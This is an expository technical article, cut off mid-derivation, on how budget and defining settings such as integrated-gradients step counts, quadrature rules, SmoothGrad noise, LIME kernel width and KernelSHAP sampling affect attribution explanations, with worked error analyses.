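# How step counts, sample counts and other settings affect attribution explanations, and how to choose them

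## What attribution methods compute and which settings they have

Attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts can be pixels, words or table columns, and for images the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture. Developers use the scores to debug models, and specialists can use them to check a prediction that they have to act on. Nearly every method has settings that the user must choose, such as how many random samples to draw or how large a patch of the image to cover, and the scores depend on those choices.

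LIME explains an image classifier's prediction by hiding random regions of the image and recording how the output changes. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, ran it repeatedly on one photograph, for which the classifier ResNet-50 gave the label "match stick" a probability of 0.535. They changed only the seed, the number that fixes LIME's random draws, and got a different heatmap each time.

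The heatmaps differed, even though the model and photograph were the same, because LIME computes its scores from a random sample of masked images. In their seed experiments, Bansal and colleagues divided each image into 50 regions. Each region can be hidden or visible, so there are 2^50 (about 10^15) possible masked images, and a run evaluates the model on perhaps a thousand of them. Changing the seed changes the sample, so the fitted scores differ somewhat.

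*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a more exact definition. For a model $F$, an input $x$ with $n$ features, and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction $F(x)$, relative to the baseline. The baseline is a reference input, such as a black image, that represents the absence of signal. Bansal and colleagues write the attribution map as $A(f, x, \mathcal{H})$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of settings. Their notation is more explicit because it includes the settings alongside the model and the image.

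### Five methods and their formulas

The function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is useful for comparing the methods. It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a method that uses only the gradient at that point gives the feature no credit, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplying by the change in the feature:

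$$\ell(\alpha) = x' + \alpha\,(x - x'), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \partial_i F\bigl(\ell(\alpha)\bigr)\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{x_i - x_i'}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \partial_i F\bigl(\ell(k/m)\bigr)$$

Here $\ell(\alpha)$ is the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input, and $\partial_i F$ is the gradient with respect to feature $i$. The user wants the integral, and the computer approximates it with a sum over $m$ points, where $m$ is the step count. In the example, with baseline 0, the integral is 1, and the sum is 0.8 with ten steps and 0.98 with a hundred. If the user moves the baseline to 1, the answer becomes 0 at any step count, because the function is flat between 1 and 2.

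Exact IG scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The difference between the sum of the computed scores and this total is the completeness gap. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, a PyTorch implementation, returns this gap as the "convergence delta" and offers five rules for placing and weighting the points along the line.

SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, conjectured that the gradient fluctuates sharply over distances too small for a human to notice, which makes its value at any single point a poor guide. They therefore averaged it over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

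$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Sliding-patch occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score at position $i$ is the drop in output

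$$a_i = f(x) - f(\bar{x}^{\,i}),$$

where $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ is the image with the patch centred on $i$. To save time, users usually move the patch several pixels at once (the stride) and interpolate between positions. A 29-pixel patch on a 224-pixel-wide image has 66 × 66 = 4,356 positions at stride 3 and 38,416 at stride 1. The method draws nothing at random, so the seed plays no part.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, replaces the model near one input with a linear model that a person can read. For an image, LIME first cuts the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, runs the model on each of the $N$ resulting pictures $z$, and fits a linear function $g$ to the outputs:

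$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\, \bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ lists which superpixels are visible, and $D$ is a distance between the altered picture and the original. The kernel width $\nu$ sets how fast a picture's weight falls with that distance. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the number of superpixels with non-zero coefficients to a chosen $K$. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

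Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. For attribution the players are the $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the coalition $S$ are known. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the value of feature $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr),$$

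which is the feature's average effect over all orders in which the features could arrive. The exact sum runs over every coalition, and 30 features already have about a billion.

KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, avoids this with a regression much like LIME's. They proved that the coefficients of the fitted linear model equal the Shapley values when each coalition $S$ of the $d$ features has the weight $(d-1) \big/ \bigl[\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)\bigr]$. With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. KernelSHAP draws $n$ coalitions according to these weights and solves the regression on them alone. Unlike in LIME, the user has no kernel width to choose. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's weighting as heuristic and show that its usual choices do not recover the Shapley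 values.

KernelSHAP leaves open how to treat unknown features. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the known features, and they approximate it in two ways. One replaces the unknown features with values from other rows of data, as if the features were independent. The other, which is cruder, replaces them with their averages. When features are correlated, the three versions can give different values of $v(S)$, and so different Shapley values.

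The choice of method is also a decision of this sort. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG assigns the whole change to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values split the change equally, because whichever feature is added last raises the minimum. Both results are exact, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

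### Budget settings and defining settings

SmoothGrad has two settings. The noise level $\sigma$ determines the value the score converges to, and the number of noisy copies $n$ determines how close a run typically gets to that value. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 below $x = 1$ and 0 above it, so the score at $x = 2$ is the share of noisy copies that land below 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the score converges to 0.159 as $n$ grows. A run with 50 copies typically gives a score between 0.11 and 0.21, and a run with 5,000 copies typically gives one within about 0.005 of the limit. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit is 0.023.

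In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) derive the general result that, as the number of noisy copies $n$ goes to infinity, SmoothGrad approaches the convolution of the gradient with the noise distribution, a fixed map determined by $\sigma$. They criticize this limit because it includes gradients at inputs that no real image could produce. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with $\sigma$ at 20% of the pixel range, 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range possible for a real image, and averaging more copies does not remove the gradients at these inputs. They propose adjusting $\sigma$ for each pixel, which gives a method with a different limit.

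The number of copies is a budget setting, which determines how much computation goes into approximating a fixed quantity. The noise level is a defining setting because it changes the quantity itself. In IG, the step count is a budget setting and the baseline is a defining setting. In occlusion, the patch size is a defining setting, and the stride is a budget setting if the target is the map at stride 1. Defining settings can also affect runtime, since a larger patch has fewer positions to visit.

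The random seed belongs with budget settings such as the sample count, although changing it does not make a method more accurate on average. In a sampling method, the seed determines the error in a particular run, and that error shrinks as the number of samples grows.

Runtime is easiest to compare in model evaluations, because the time in seconds depends too much on the model. An evaluation is one forward pass through the model, plus a backward pass if the method needs a gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 LIME samples in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took them around ten minutes. For IG, Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 evaluations are usually enough.

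| Method | Budget settings | Defining settings | Cost in model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | step count $m$; integration rule | baseline; path from baseline to input | $m$, with gradients |
| SmoothGrad | number of noisy copies $n$; seed | noise level $\sigma$ | $n$, with gradients |
| Sliding-patch occlusion | stride $s$ | patch size $p$; fill colour | one per patch position, plus one for the intact image; $\lfloor (w-p)/s + 1 \rfloor^2$ positions for an image $w$ pixels wide |
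| LIME | number of samples $N$; seed | kernel width $\nu$ (also affects convergence speed); distance measure; superpixels; fill colour; cap $K$ | $N$ |
| KernelSHAP | number of coalitions $n$; number of background rows $b$ averaged for each coalition; seed | how unknown features are filled in; which data supply the background rows | about $n \times b$ |

### Settings that do both jobs

Theory supports putting LIME's kernel width in the defining column. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) both prove that with enough samples the explanation settles around a fixed value. That value depends on the width. For example, in one document from the text study, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2.

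The kernel width also affects how many samples LIME needs. A picture at distance 0.5 from the original has a weight of 0.64 when the width is 0.75, but about 10^-11 when the width is 0.1. At the smaller width, nearly all of the $N$ model evaluations are of pictures that barely affect the fit. *GLIME* (2023) traces much of LIME's instability to this. When the weights are so small, the penalty term in LIME's regression outweighs the data and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, got exactly zero for every coefficient at a width of 0.1 on a tabular wine dataset.

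In ordinary LIME, widening the kernel makes the results more stable but also changes what they describe. A variant in *GLIME* separates these two effects. It draws more of its samples close to the original input, whereas LIME samples widely and then gives distant samples less weight. The variant converges to the same limit as LIME, but exponentially faster. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats the choice of kernel width in LIME as a trade-off, since a wider kernel makes reruns agree better but makes the linear model fit the original model worse. There is no standard way to choose the width, and *Green LIME* (2025) still lists the choice as under discussion.

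The iteration count of a mask optimiser is also hard to classify as purely a budget setting. Meaningful Perturbation, a method by Fong and Vedaldi, searches for the smallest region that destroys the prediction when blurred. It improves an initial mask by gradient descent, and each iteration takes roughly one gradient evaluation. The iteration count would be an ordinary budget setting if the search had a single best mask to find.

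Such problems often have many local optima, as Bansal and colleagues point out, and users stop the search after a number of iterations chosen by rule of thumb. Stopping later can therefore produce a different mask rather than a sharper version of the same one. When the seed sets the starting mask, it can also determine which optimum the search reaches, and running more iterations may not change that.

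### Accuracy, repeatability and faithfulness

A user may want to know whether a score was computed accurately, whether a rerun would give the same score, and whether the score describes the model faithfully. A score can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. In the one-variable example, ten-step IG returns 0.8 on every run, which is repeatable but a fifth too low. LIME with a fixed seed likewise gives identical scores on every run, with the same sampling error each time.

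An explanation has converged when further steps or samples would change it by less than a stated tolerance. For methods with a fixed target, convergence indicates both accuracy and repeatability, since two runs close to the same value are close to each other. A mask optimiser can converge to different results from different starting points, so its repeatability needs a separate check. Convergence does not indicate faithfulness. For example, the plain gradient at $x = 2$ is exactly 0 after a single evaluation, which correctly describes the effect of a tiny change to the input but is misleading about how the output came to be 1.

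Faithfulness is also much harder to measure. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or artefacts of altering the input, so they argued from axioms instead. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, meaning that an explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input, and they mention a case where LIME cannot provide it. A classifier might label photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint. The tint is in every superpixel, so scores for the presence or absence of superpixels cannot express the reason, and more samples would only make the estimates of those scores more precise.

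## Mathematical analysis of step counts

The step count of IG is the easiest budget setting to analyse, because the method draws nothing at random and its target is an ordinary integral over one variable. Write

$$g_i(\alpha) = \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

for the gradient of feature $i$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input. To approximate the integral of $g_i$, IG needs a quadrature rule, which places the points and weights the gradients there. One backward pass returns the gradients of all features, so the cost depends on the number of points and not on the number of features.

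### Quadrature rules and error rates

All four rules divide the path into $m$ steps of equal width. The left-hand rule evaluates the gradient at the start of each step, the right-hand rule at the end, and the midpoint rule in the middle. Each of these three then averages its $m$ gradients. The trapezoid rule takes the mean of the left-hand and right-hand averages. The left-hand and right-hand rules share every evaluation point except the two ends of the path, so the trapezoid rule needs only $m+1$ gradients.

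Gauss-Legendre quadrature spaces its $m$ points more closely near both ends of the path and gives each point its own weight. Its main property is that it integrates every polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$ exactly. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build on this property in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*.

When $g$ is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives the leading term of each error (the sum minus the integral):

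$$\text{right, left: } \pm\frac{g(1)-g(0)}{2m}, \qquad \text{midpoint: } -\frac{g'(1)-g'(0)}{24m^2}, \qquad \text{trapezoid: } +\frac{g'(1)-g'(0)}{12m^2}$$

Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the error of the left-hand and right-hand rules and quarters the error of the other two. The Gauss-Legendre error falls exponentially as $m$ increases if $g$ is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point of the path. The table shows the rules applied to $F(x) = x^3$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The gradient is $3x^2$ and the exact attribution is 1.

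| Rule | Gradients for $m$ steps | Error for a smooth gradient | Result with 10 steps | Result with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand | $m$ | proportional to $1/m$ | 0.855 | 0.98505 |
| Right-hand | $m$ | proportional to $1/m$ | 1.155 | 1.01505 |
| Midpoint | $m$ | proportional to $1/m^2$ | 0.9975 | 0.999975 |
| Trapezoid | $m+1$ | proportional to $1/m^2$ | 1.005 | 1.00005 |
| Gauss-Legendre | $m$ | exponentially small | 1 (exact from 2 points) | 1 |

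The $1/m$ rate also appears in practice. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, bend IG's path to follow known causal links between features, and their completeness gap roughly halved with every doubling of the steps. Their method also estimates an extra derivative by finite differences, which has an error of the same order, so the measurement does not isolate the quadrature error. For plain IG on a linear model, they found a gap of less than one ten-millionth of the change in output. This gap is only rounding error, because a linear model has a constant gradient and every rule is therefore exact with a single step.

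### Kinks and saturated regions

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ and so have a kink at $z = 0$. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) proves that if ReLUs are a network's only nonlinearities, its gradient stays constant along a line until some unit switches on or off. As a result, $g_i$ is piecewise constant in $\alpha$. The error formulas above assume derivatives that do not exist where $g_i$ jumps, so the fast rates no longer apply.

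A single unit is enough to show this. Take $f(x) = \max(0, x - 0.93)$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The gradient is 0 up to 0.93 and 1 beyond it, so the exact attribution is 0.07. The right-hand rule returns the share of its points that lie above 0.93:

- With 10 steps, only the point at 1.0 qualifies, and the result is 0.10.
- With 50 steps, the points at 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 and 1.00 qualify, and the result is 0.08.
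- With 100 steps, seven points qualify, and the result is 0.07 (taking the gradient at the kink itself as 0, the usual convention).

The last result is exact only because the kink falls on a grid point. With 101 steps the answer moves back to 0.079. Similarly, 14 steps give 0.071 and 15 give 0.133. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the same behaviour in real networks, where 5 points could be very accurate when 4 or 6 were poor, and called it a "lucky guess". They therefore accepted a step count as sufficient only if the error also stayed low when up to five more points were added.

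Better integration rules do not help much here. With ten steps, the trapezoid rule gives 0.05 and the midpoint rule 0.10. Ten-point Gauss-Legendre quadrature gives 0.108, which is slightly worse than the right-hand rule. The trapezoid rule happens to be exact with 50 steps but gives 0.065 with 100.

An error bound proportional to $1/m$ still holds. If $V$ is the sum of the absolute sizes of all the jumps and other changes in $g$ along the path, the error is at most $V/m$ for the left-hand and right-hand rules and at most $V/(2m)$ for the midpoint and trapezoid rules. In this example $V = 1$, so the right-hand rule needs 1,000 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.001. The midpoint rule reaches that accuracy on $x^3$ with 16 steps.

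A deep network has thousands of small jumps along the path instead of one large one, and together they can approximate a smooth curve. This may be why the trapezoid rule still helped in Sotoudeh and Thakur's experiments, where it needed 20–40% fewer points per image on average. But on every network they tested, it was less accurate than the left-hand and right-hand rules for some images.

Saturation causes errors even when the function is smooth. A region is saturated if the output barely changes there, so the gradient is close to 0. Consider $F(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-200(x - 0.55)})$, again with $x$ going from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the rise in $F$ happens between $x = 0.53$ and $x = 0.57$, and the exact attribution is 1 to many decimal places. The ten-step right-hand rule has no point inside that interval and returns 0.002. The ten-step midpoint rule has one point there, at $x = 0.55$, where the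 gradient peaks at 50. It gives that point a tenth of the weight and returns 5.

With 100 steps the right-hand rule gives 1.002, and with 200 it is correct to six decimal places. The fast rates apply to this function only once the steps are narrower than the transition. With fewer steps than that, adding a few can make the answer better or worse.

Integrated gradients can also fail in ways that no step count fixes. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines the integral for functions whose partial derivatives exist at almost every point of the path, so isolated kinks are harmless. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the stricter condition of a continuous gradient and notes that networks with ReLU and max functions may not meet it. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and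 input (1, 1), the whole straight-line path follows the kink where the two features are equal. The gradient exists nowhere on this path, so the scores depend on which gradient the software returns for a tie.

### The completeness identity and its gap

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Moving along the path changes every feature at the constant rate $x_i - x_i'$, so the output changes at the rate

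$$h(\alpha) = \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\, g_i(\alpha).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 h(\alpha)\, d\alpha = F(x) - F(x').$$

Now replace the integral with a rule that has points $\alpha_k$ and weights $w_k$. Every feature uses the same points and weights, so the sum over features can move inside the sum over points. If $\hat a_i$ denotes the computed score of feature $i$, then

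$$\sum_i \hat a_i - \bigl(F(x) - F(x')\bigr) = \sum_k w_k\, h(\alpha_k) - \int_0^1 h(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

The left side is the signed completeness gap, and the right side is the quadrature error for $h$, the rate of change of the whole output. Feng and colleagues prove this equality for the right-hand rule and a continuously differentiable model, and use it to justify the gap as a measure of numerical error. Calculating the gap takes little computation because, beyond the scores, it needs only the outputs at the input and the baseline.

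With one feature, the gap is the error of the score. In the ReLU example with ten steps, both are 0.03. With several features, the gap is the sum of their separate errors $e_i = \hat a_i - \mathrm{IG}_i$, and positive errors can offset negative ones:

$$\Bigl|\sum_i e_i\Bigr| \le \sum_i |e_i|$$

So the gap is only a lower bound on the total error, as Swain and Singhi (2024) acknowledge in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*. A large gap proves that the scores are wrong, but they can also be wrong when the gap is small. For a colour image 224 pixels wide and high, the gap combines 150,528 errors into one number.

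The offset can be total. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1^2 - x_2^2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Along the path, the two gradients are $1 + 2\alpha$ and $1 - 2\alpha$, so the exact attributions are 2 and 0. The right-hand rule with $m$ steps gives

$$\hat a_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \left(1 + \frac{2k}{m}\right) = 2 + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad \hat a_2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \left(1 - \frac{2k}{m}\right) = -\frac{1}{m}.$$

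The scores add up to exactly 2 for every $m$, so the gap is always 0. However, the individual scores are 3 and −1 with one step, and 2.1 and −0.1 with ten. The second feature gets a negative score at every finite step count, although its true score is 0. The gap is still 0 because it depends only on how accurately the rule integrates the output's rate of change along the diagonal. The two squares cancel there, so the output is $2\alpha$ and its rate of change is constant, which any rule integrates exactly.

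Swain and Singhi expect very inaccurate maps to have a large gap on average, even after some errors have cancelled. This is reasonable for typical images, but the mathematics does not guarantee it, and results from real networks give reason for doubt. Sotoudeh and Thakur used enough steps for the scores to add up approximately to the change in output, then compared them with exact IG. On three image classifiers, the scores still had mean relative errors of 24% to 45%.

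### Where to place the points

The error of a Riemann sum depends on how fast the gradient changes between neighbouring points. Swain and Singhi derive a bound for the left-hand rule with points $\alpha_0 < \alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_n$ at any spacing. Within one step, they approximate $g$ by its tangent at the left end. The rule treats $g$ as constant there, so it omits a triangle whose area is half the slope times the squared width of the step. If $\delta_i$ is the width of the step that starts at $\alpha_i$, adding up the triangles gives

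$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \sum_{i} \frac{\delta_i^2}{2}\, |g'(\alpha_i)|.$$

Because the error from each step grows with the square of its width, a wide step adds a large error where the gradient changes quickly and very little where it is flat. Points should therefore be dense in the fast-changing parts of the path and sparse in the saturated ones. For a large number of points, the best density is proportional to $\sqrt{|g'|}$, so steps should be half as wide where the gradient changes four times as fast.

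Suppose that $|g'|$ is 100 times larger on one tenth of the path than on the rest. The best spacing then puts just over half of the points in that tenth and cuts the bound to a third of its value for equal steps. The error still falls in proportion to $1/m$, so better spacing reduces it only by a constant factor.

Swain and Singhi's algorithm, RiemannOpt, estimates $|g'|$ from the differences between gradients at 128 equally spaced points, averaged over all pixels and 200 ImageNet images. It then searches numerically for the positions that minimise the bound, which the user reuses for every later image. For IG on the classifier InceptionV3, the gradients changed fastest at about $\alpha = 0.1$, where the image becomes bright enough to emerge from the black baseline. For Blur IG, whose path starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, they changed fastest at about 0.8. Placement mattered most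 when there were few points, and at 128 points it made almost no difference for IG.

Using differences instead of true derivatives is essential for ReLU networks. In the example with the kink at 0.93, $g'$ is 0 everywhere except at the jump, so applying the bound with the true derivative would give an error of 0. The difference between two points on either side of the jump is nonzero, and averaging over many images spreads the jumps into a smooth curve. The resulting positions suit typical images, but an individual image may have its important jumps elsewhere.

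Guided IG, a variant that chooses its path step by step to avoid steep gradients, gained little from the same procedure. Swain and Singhi suggest this is because its path depends on the number and position of the points. Adding steps to Guided IG can therefore change the integral being approximated as well as the accuracy of the approximation.

### Attributions without numerical approximation

Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm computes the integral exactly for piecewise-linear networks. It follows the straight line through the network layer by layer and solves for each position where a ReLU unit's input changes sign or a max-pooling unit (which outputs the largest of several values) switches to a different input. These positions divide the path into pieces with a constant gradient. Multiplying the gradient of each piece by the piece's length and adding the results gives exact IG.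 For $\max(0, x - 0.93)$, there are two pieces, so two gradients are enough to compute $0.93 \times 0 + 0.07 \times 1 = 0.07$.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the partition with a toy network for loan applications. Its first output is $\max(0,\, -1.7\,a + b + 3)$, where $a$ is age in years and $b$ is income in thousands of dollars. Suppose the baseline is a 20-year-old earning \$30,000 and the input is a 30-year-old earning \$50,000. The unit switches on a third of the way from baseline to input, so the exact attributions are $-1.7 \times 10 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = -11.33$ for age and $20 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 13.33$ for income. They add up to 2, the change in output. The ten-step right-hand rule gives −11.9 and 14.0. Their sum differs from the change in output by only 0.1, but the individual scores are off by 0.57 and 0.67.

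ExactLine requires every layer to be piecewise linear. Convolutions, ReLU, max pooling and batch normalisation with fixed statistics qualify, but layer normalisation, attention, tanh and softmax do not. This excludes transformers and means that the user must explain a score from before the softmax. ExactLine also needs a separate gradient for each linear piece, and the number of pieces averaged 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 per image for three networks of increasing size trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. On the largest network, the trapezoid rule came within 5% of the exact answer with about 220 points.

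Swain and Singhi say large models need about 14,000 gradients per image, but that figure comes from a CIFAR-10 network, which is small compared with ImageNet classifiers. On large ImageNet networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur needed over an hour just to find the pieces, mostly because of max pooling. They recommend exact IG for small networks, and for larger ones they suggest running it on a test set to learn how many steps ordinary IG needs.

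Feng and colleagues instead design the model so that the integral can be computed exactly. Their graph neural network, which makes predictions from nodes and the links between them, replaces ReLU with the polynomial $z + \theta z^2$ and normalisation with plain rescaling. The output is then a polynomial in the inputs, and each block can double its degree. After $L$ blocks the gradient has degree at most $2^L - 1$, so $2^{L-1}$ Gauss-Legendre points give exact IG. Their four-block network needs eight points, but a ten-block network would need 512, so the approach suits shallow models. Their network's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an ordinary network's on all five datasets they tried. Someone who already has a trained ReLU network would have to train a new model to use the method.

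A single gradient suffices for another class of networks. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) considers networks in which multiplying the input by any $\alpha > 0$ multiplies the output by the same $\alpha$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Differentiating $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ with respect to the input shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$. With a baseline of zero, the integrand is therefore constant, and exact IG is

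$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i\, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The formula can fail if either condition isn't met. For example, the function $\max(0, x - 0.93)$ has a bias of −0.93, and at $x = 1$ the formula gives an attribution of 1 instead of 0.07. With a nonzero baseline, the path no longer follows a ray from the origin, so the gradient can change along it.

Propagation rules also need just one backward pass, but they generally compute something other than IG. They pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, with a fixed rule for dividing it at each operation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply a set of these rules called RelP to the neurons of language models. RelP holds the attention weights, the denominators of normalisation layers and the gates inside activation functions constant at their values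 for the current input. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient to each. These rules keep the total score the same at every layer, so completeness holds without integration. The method requires a hand-written rule for each type of nonlinear operation in the model.

A gated unit, a common component of language models, shows how RelP differs from IG. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \cdot x_2\,\sigma(x_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the gate, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 0.731. RelP holds $\sigma(x_2)$ fixed and splits the product equally, giving 0.366 to each feature. IG lets $\sigma(x_2)$ vary along the path and gives 0.329 to $x_1$ and 0.402 to $x_2$. Both pairs add up to the change in output, so a completeness check cannot distinguish the two methods.

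Completeness is a weak condition, since a method could satisfy it by attributing the entire change in output to one arbitrary pixel. Lundstrom and colleagues note that integrating the gradient along any path from baseline to input satisfies it. They also show that the other axioms narrow the choice less than Sundararajan and colleagues had claimed. Methods that integrate along paths where a feature moves away from its final value and back again satisfy the same four axioms, and excluding them requires another axiom.

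A different quantity may still serve a given purpose better. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of components that account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, and ranking components by RelP worked better than ranking them by IG in almost all settings. But they ran IG with only ten backward passes, so the comparison reflects both the difference between the two quantities and any quadrature error left after ten steps.

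## Mathematical analysis of sample counts

For SmoothGrad, LIME and most Shapley value estimators, a short statistical calculation shows how fast the differences between explanations from different random seeds shrink as the number of samples grows.

### The square-root law

Suppose one random draw produces a value $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and a method averages $n$ independent draws. The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing their sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

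$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{1}{n^2}\, n s^2 = \frac{s^2}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between one run's average and the value it approaches as the sample count $n$ grows. Halving it takes four times as many samples, and each additional decimal digit of precision takes a hundred times as many. If a feature's marginal contribution (the change in output when the feature joins a coalition) has a standard deviation of 0.2, a standard error of 0.01 needs $(0.2/0.01)^2 = 400$ samples, and 0.005 needs 1,600. At such counts the average is roughly normally distributed, so with 400 samples about 95% of runs give an average within 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.02, of the value it approaches.

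Quadrature for IG converges faster than the square-root law, but that law doesn't require smoothness, so kinks in a ReLU network do not affect it. The user can estimate the standard deviation $s$ from the same draws, or use a worst-case bound: values confined to a range of width $R$ have a standard deviation of at most $R/2$. If the output is a probability, marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 1 and 10,000 samples guarantee a standard error of at most 0.01, though most features need far fewer.

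For SmoothGrad, each draw is one gradient. In the earlier one-variable example, the gradient is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the score converges to $p$ and a single draw has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At a noise level of 1, 50 copies give a standard error of 0.052, a third of the score. At a noise level of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.021, but this is nearly as large as the score, and about a third of runs return exactly 0 because all 50 gradients are 0. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the score requires about 530 copies at the higher noise level and 4,300 at the lower one.

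The law also applies to Shapley values estimated from random orderings. The method draws a random order of the $d$ features, adds them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A feature's average change over $T$ orderings estimates its Shapley value. In *SHAP@k*, Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2023) use the 95% interval $\hat\phi_i \pm 1.96\, s_i/\sqrt{T}$ and point out that the number of samples needed for a given width grows with the variance $s_i^2$, so a feature with twice the standard deviation needs four times as many orderings for the same width.

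Each ordering takes $d-1$ model evaluations, and all orderings share two more. With 400 orderings, ten features require 3,602 evaluations and thirty require 11,602. The changes along one ordering always add up to the full change in output, so the completeness gap is 0 after a single ordering and does not measure the sampling error. The same is true of KernelSHAP, which imposes the correct sum as a constraint.

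Adding orderings or coalitions does not reduce the error from sampling background rows. If $v(S)$ is an average over $b$ background rows and a run reuses the same rows throughout, the run converges to the Shapley values for those rows. Shapley values are linear in $v$, so this limit is the average of $b$ single-row Shapley values. If these have a standard deviation of 0.1 across rows, 100 rows leave an error of about 0.01. If the run instead draws a new row with each coalition, this error also shrinks as coalitions are added. Covert and Lee did the equivalent for two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and it converged much faster than computing the full average for every coalition.

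### KernelSHAP and its unbiased version

KernelSHAP fits all the scores in one regression, so each evaluation contributes to every score. Write a coalition as a vector $z$ of zeros and ones, and let $Z$ be a random coalition drawn with probability proportional to its KernelSHAP weight. The exact Shapley values minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(v(\mathbf 0) + Z^\top\beta - v(Z)\bigr)^2\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf 1^\top \beta = v(\mathbf 1) - v(\mathbf 0),$$

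where $v(\mathbf 0)$ and $v(\mathbf 1)$ are the outputs with no features and with all of them. The solution depends on two averages, $A = \mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]$ and $b = \mathbb{E}[Z(v(Z) - v(\mathbf 0))]$:

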